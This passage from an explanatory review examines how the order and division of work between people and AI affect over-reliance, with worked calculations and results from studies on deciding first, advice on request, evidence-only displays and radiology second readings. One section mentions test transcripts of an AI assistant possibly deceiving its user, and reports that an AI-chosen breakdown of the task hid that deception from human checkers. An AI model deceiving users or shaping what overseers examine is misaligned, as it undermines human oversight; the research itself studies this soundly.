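Suppose the automation misses 10% of malfunctions and the person catches 30% of those misses, so together they detect 93%. During a manual spell, the person alone detects 75%. If *D*, the share of misses the person catches, then rises to 60%, the joint rate becomes 96%. With one malfunction a minute, a ten-minute manual spell loses 1.8 detections. If the gain fades evenly over the next 40 minutes, it adds only 0.6. On these assumptions, a manual spell increases total detections only when the automation misses more than about 19% of malfunctions. Manual spells therefore suit poor systems better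 than good ones, unless the automation keeps running in the background and someone later compares its answers with the person's.

Frequent switching may itself worsen performance. In the Navy programme, people who alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks did no worse when they returned to manual control. In another experiment, control of the tracking task changed between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse when it changed more often. That result came from a preliminary analysis, and in some sessions people chose when to hand over the task, so those who were struggling may have handed it over more often.

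The main drawback of planted errors is that they cause more false alarms. The imaginary reviewer from earlier has a d′ of 1.9 and treats a missed error as ten times as bad as a needless rejection. The AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong outputs the reviewer sees from 1% to about 10%. If the reviewer can't recognise the planted errors and adjusts fully to the new error rate, the results for the real outputs are as follows.

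| | No planted errors | 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 990 | 15 | 184 |

The reviewer catches about four more real errors, but also rejects 169 more good outputs and has 10% more work. Even ignoring the extra work, this is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 38 times as bad as a needless rejection. Airports may accept such a trade, because a false alarm usually means searching a bag and a missed bomb can kill hundreds of people. A company checking routine data probably should not accept it. Planting fewer errors would shift the reviewer's threshold for rejecting outputs less, and could still make it possible to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

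More careful review also takes time. Suppose it adds five minutes to each programming task and raises the chance of catching a silent defect by 25 percentage points. If one task in ten contains such a defect, a team would have to review 40 tasks, on average, to catch one more, which would take 200 extra minutes. The team might spend that time on code that handles payments but not on a throwaway script.

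None of these experiments establishes how often to interrupt people. For someone watching a stream, the classic test supports about ten minutes of manual work in every 50, but the later null results make that uncertain. The case is better for showing reviewers of finished work the silent errors they missed soon after each batch, because they learn both that something can go wrong and what to look for. The programming study did this after only three tasks. An organisation could start with batches about that short and lengthen them for as long as reviewers keep catching the errors it plants.

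## Whether changing the order and division of the work reduces over-reliance

With prompts and interruptions, the AI still answers first and a person checks the answer. A designer can also change this arrangement by having the person answer first, hiding the AI's verdict, or giving the person only part of the problem. These changes take more effort than a prompt because people have to do some of the work the AI was meant to save them.

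### Deciding first

Officials in Catalonia use a risk-rating system called RisCanvi when they assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. They disagree with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) cite these figures in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* and suggest that the order of the steps may help explain why officials disagree so rarely. Officials typically see the rating first and then confirm or modify it, so the rating could act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

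To test this, the researchers asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. Judgements and modified ratings could be high, medium or low.

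| Case with the wrong AI rating | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the rating | 43% | 34% |
| Adopted the wrong rating | 14% | 20% |

The large gap in the top row shows that seeing a wrong rating harms people's judgement, but not that judging first protects them, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the rating. When both groups could see the rating, the gap was 9 points and not statistically significant. The gap between the groups' final answers was smaller still, at 6 points (43% against 37%).

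Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's wrong rating and only 32 were right afterwards. Ten adopted the AI's rating, and the remaining 32 settled on "medium". The AI's rating mostly left people undecided, which a measure of over-reliance would miss, even though "medium" was also wrong for a defendant whom every witness had cleared.

A second experiment with 260 people used nine cases, all with clear-cut testimony and three with a wrong rating. Participants judged the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71, respectively.

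With the rating on screen, the groups again performed almost identically. In the group that judged first, 31% were right about all three cases and 21% adopted a wrong rating at least once, compared with 30% and 24% in the other group. Some apparent changes of mind may come from the change of scale, since a person who had answered 35 out of 100 could reasonably choose "medium" when the options were high, medium and low.

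Three years earlier, Buçinca and colleagues had tested deciding first as one of three forcing designs. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. Some answered alone first and could update their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

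When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people with a forcing design identified the right ingredient in only 27% of these meals, while people with no AI did so in 49%. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

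It did not improve results overall. Across all the meals, people with a forcing design picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Each person judged 24 meals, 12 with each of two designs, and the AI was wrong about three in each set of 12. The share of its right suggestions that people followed must then have been about

(12 × 57% − 3 × 27%) / 9 = 67% with forcing

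(12 × 56% − 3 × 8%) / 9 = 72% without it.

People seem to have rejected more wrong suggestions only by rejecting more right ones as well. If the AI had been wrong less than a quarter of the time, the same tradeoff would have lowered accuracy.

Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence specifically for deciding first. However, the published averages combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the effect of deciding first may be larger or smaller than the combined effect.

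Other results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be rearrested. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", the inclination toward effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people high in this trait benefited more, so an average benefit may not reach every reviewer.

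### Clinging to the first answer

People who answer before seeing advice may want to defend their answer. If they stick to it, they will accept less wrong advice but also reject more good advice. Lin et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, note that people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their initial judgement, and that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. They also cite a contrary case in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

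*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that sticking to an initial answer can hurt performance. In the experiment, 27 people worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The screen listed the AI's accuracy as about 76%.

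People were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. If the AI was as accurate as stated on the screen, they closed only a third of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's. The explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. But average confidence was 3.66 out of 5 among people who got most of the puzzles wrong, which suggests that confidence was not a reliable reason to keep an answer.

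In a later experiment by the same researchers, people saw the AI's answer from the start. The AI solved about 60% of these puzzles correctly. People who saw its answers, with or without further support, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, compared with 24.6% for people without AI. Seeing the answers therefore closed more than 80% of the gap between unaided people and the AI. The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive because they used different people and puzzles, but it fits the idea that answering first makes people less likely to change their answers to match the AI's.

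Many experiments can't show whether deciding before seeing advice reduces reliance on it, because every participant decides first and no comparison group sees the advice first. These experiments use the initial decision to measure reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard procedure, the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a prediction, receives advice and then makes a final decision. The difference between the two decisions shows how far the advice moved that person.

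An independent first answer can still be valuable if someone else settles the disagreements. Agudo and colleagues recommend something like this, with the AI giving a second opinion on a human decision and an outside auditor or committee having the last word. Suppose a reviewer is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on the right answer in 72% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 2%, and disagree in 26%. If a third person resolves a share *x* of the disagreements correctly,

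accuracy = 72% + 26% × *x*.

This beats the AI alone only if *x*, the share of disagreements resolved correctly, is above 69%. A third person who is right about 80% of the disagreements would raise accuracy to about 93%. This requires a full human judgement of every case and a second one for a quarter of them. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because some cases are hard for both people and AI, so the two will agree on a wrong answer in more than 2% of cases.

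### Asking for advice

A less demanding design hides the AI's answer behind a button. The person looks at the case and asks for advice only if they want it. They can go wrong by asking when they don't need to, or by not asking when they are confident but wrong.

*Is it auto or manual?* reports two experiments with a cloud of moving dots that told people an algorithm's recommendations would be right 70% of the time. Without advice, people were right about 95% of the time on the easier displays and 55% on the harder ones. In one experiment, they could choose whether to seek a recommendation. When the algorithm was 80% accurate instead of 70%, people sought more recommendations on the easier displays, where they hardly needed them.

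A short calculation shows how little such advice was worth. Assume that the dots can move in only two directions. Someone who is 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1 in their favour. If an algorithm that is right 80% of the time disagrees, those odds fall to

19 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 4.75 to 1,

so they should still be about 83% sure and keep their answer. Someone who is 55% sure should switch even if the algorithm is only 70% accurate, because their confidence should fall to about 34%. But 95% is an average, and people may have asked mainly on the easier displays that left them in doubt.

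In the other experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. With the shorter wait, people more often examined the recommendation and then disagreed with it. Their response times suggested at least two kinds of user. Some quickly agreed, as if making a better-than-chance guess, while others tried to combine the recommendation with what they saw.

Neither experiment directly compared advice on request with automatic advice. Buçinca's button allowed such a comparison, but it did not differ significantly from the other forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues also included the button because unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's first idea may provoke resistance, so people might listen more willingly to advice they have asked for. People who are wrong but confident would not benefit, because they have no reason to click. The button also wouldn't help someone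 watching a stream for rare failures, because they don't know that there is anything to ask about.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also gather the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. The person then has no AI conclusion to approve, but a one-sided selection of evidence can still mislead them, and they can miss a document that the AI did not find.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an AI assistant on people checking facts in AI output. The assistant made the checkers more accurate, but they over-relied on it when it showed its label, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, by contrast, withholding the recommendation did not reliably improve accuracy, and people took two thirds longer to decide than with a recommendation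 alone. Showing only evidence may suit fact-checking better because a good document can settle the question, whereas the evidence in a word puzzle still needs interpreting.

*Show me the evidence* looked at a related case where people saw the AI's verdict but could easily read what it was based on. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, they could open two documents on the same screen before choosing between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". Two thirds of the participants also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

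People used 36% of the wrong predictions and 73% of the right ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly. But fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation (55% and 57% for the two kinds) than when they had none (83%). Only three participants opened no documents. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed 10% to 28% of the links, so putting the evidence on the same screen may matter more than adding an explanation.

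Every group could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much over-reliance the evidence prevented. The 27% of correct predictions that people did not use overstates under-reliance, because a person could believe the verdict and still want more research before publishing it.

A pilot for this experiment comes closer than any of the main experiments to testing the wording of the question. The researchers first asked three participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. These participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they asked the next two participants whether to use its prediction and gave them five minutes per claim. These two paid more attention to the AI.

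This is only an observation, because it involved five people and two things changed at once. But it is what one would expect if people attend to what they are asked about. An organisation that wants an independent check would ask about the claim and leave enough time to read, which is the opposite of what these researchers did.

### Giving people part of the problem

Some questions are too hard for a person to answer alone, so that person cannot decide before seeing the AI's answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of helping in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took questions from several existing tests, including long reading passages, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user, and kept those on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, was least confident.

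In one design, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer. In the other, the model broke each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. It passed the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, to people and then combined all the answers into a final one.

The table shows the share of individual answers that were correct on 122 test questions. The two lower rows combine the researchers' figures for each source of questions.

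| | People alone | AI alone | Two likeliest answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28% | 38% | 38% | 26% |
| Deception questions | 51% | 82% | 69% | 0% |
| All other questions | 25% | 30% | 33% | 31% |

Subtasks helped on some kinds of question but failed completely on deception. The model had divided up the surface topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people could not catch the deception. The paper's introduction gives the effect on these questions as "+0pp", which reads as no change, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero. There were only 17 deception questions, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. The cause is more important, because whoever chooses the subtasks also decides which problems people will not look for.

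Showing people two answers raised their accuracy to the AI's level. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and their examples partly support them, since people tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second even when the second was right. But accuracy alone can't establish over-reliance. A person who swaps their own wrong answer for the AI's wrong answer has accepted bad advice without becoming less accurate, and a person who ignores both answers may still not know the right one. The figures do show that the second answer did not reliably help people correct the AI.

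The researchers found no such imbalance with subtasks, which they attribute to people not having seen the model's answers. But elsewhere in the paper they write that people did see the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. Until this contradiction is resolved, the result can't be used as evidence for hiding those answers.

A simpler division assigns each question entirely to either the AI or a person, depending on how confident the AI is. This improved accuracy modestly in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report that in that study the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, people alone 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%. On Xu's own wider set of 952 questions, the best combination reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

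A larger gain was possible, since people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Giving people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence did not identify them. On the deception questions, that confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which seriously limits its use for sending suspicious cases to a human.

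### Splitting the advice

Dividing up the AI's advice, instead of the task, could give people a reason to doubt it. If an AI combines several sources of information, a conflict between them might be a warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars, using an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw what it had concluded from each source.

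Seeing the two conclusions made people follow the advice more often when the conclusions agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but made no difference when they disagreed. The design made the AI more persuasive without helping people find its errors. Explanations improved accuracy, but they also made people follow the AI more whether or not it was right. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following it more often can raise accuracy even if people get no better at spotting mistakes.

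The participants' trust in agreement was not foolish. If two independent sources are each right about 75% of yes-or-no questions, then when they agree they are right

0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%

of the time. The researchers had deliberately removed this link by choosing cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two conclusions agreed or not. Real systems may fall somewhere in between, because two conclusions from one model can share the same mistake. It is harder to excuse people for ignoring disagreement, though in this experiment it carried no information either. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the advice's reliability.

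The best support to show alongside an AI's answer also depends on the task. In the later experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the AI solved about six in ten problems correctly. The table compares two kinds of support on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions.

| | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
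| Logic questions, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, people who saw an explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. This is probably because readers can easily check a written argument by comparing it with the written passage. On the visual puzzles, they would have to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes.

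Each kind of support had only 20 people per task, and the differences on the visual puzzles were not significant. For the logic questions, the researchers report identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the evidence that explanations helped people correct the AI is weaker than the evidence that they raised accuracy.

### Reading the image before the marks appear

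When radiologists use AI in a concurrent reading, its marks are on the image from the start. In a second reading, the radiologist first searches the unmarked image and records any findings, then looks at the marks and decides whether to add anything. A second reading lets radiologists decide before seeing the AI's marks, with the advantage that the marks then show them where they can look again.

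None of the imaging experiments described so far compared the two orders directly, but the search for Ts among Ls by Moher and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Let *s* be the share of targets that people find without marks, *f* the share that the AI marks, and *a* the share of correct marks that people accept on targets they had missed. If people keep all their first findings and the AI marks missed targets as often as others,

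share found in a second reading = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f* × *a*.

People without marks found 63% of the Ts, and the better set of circles marked 75% of them. With a second reading, people would therefore find 63% plus about 28% × *a*, where *a* is the share of correct marks they accept on Ts they had missed. That is more than the 78% found by people who saw those circles from the start if *a* is above about 54%.

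It is uncertain how often people would accept a correct mark that contradicted their first reading. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people shown a correct answer that contradicted their own switched to it only 34% of the time. At that rate, people would find about 72% of the targets with a second reading, fewer than with a concurrent one. If they accepted 89% of the correct marks, the rate at which they found a circled T, they would find about 88%. A mark should be easier to accept than an opinion alone, because the radiologist can look at the spot again, but faint shadows are ambiguous enough that the radiologist could easily defend a first impression.

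The advantage is clearer for targets that the AI does not mark. People found only 42% of the Ts when a circle surrounded something else, compared with 63% without circles. A second reading preserves the higher figure only if the radiologist searches as carefully as if no marks were coming and does not withdraw a finding because the AI failed to mark it. Many of Agudo's participants judged correctly at first, then revised their judgments when the AI disagreed. A rule that lets people add findings but not remove them would stop them from withdrawing correct ones, but it would also keep their false alarms and add some of the AI's.

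### Costs and effects compared

The entries for second reading are expected values from the estimate above, not measurements. Where two figures are compared, the first is for the design and the second is for the usual arrangement.

| Design | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | 14% v 20% in one experiment, not a reliable difference | Probably more, if people cling to their answers | A full judgement of every case |
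| Deciding first, asking or waiting, combined | 48% v 64% | About 33% v 28% | A 30-second delay in the waiting design |
| Advice on request alone | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | Less when people do not ask |
| Evidence without a verdict | Less in fact-checking | Slightly more in one experiment | Two thirds longer in word puzzles |
| Two likeliest answers | Unclear; accuracy rose 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, not a reliable gain | Probably less; accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right | Two explanations to read |
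| Subtasks | Does not apply, as people never judge the final answer | Does not apply | About two subtasks per question |
| Advice split by source | More when the sources agree | Less when the sources agree | Extra conclusions to read |
| Second reading | Fewer misses where the AI marks nothing | More correct marks dismissed | A full search, then a check of each mark |
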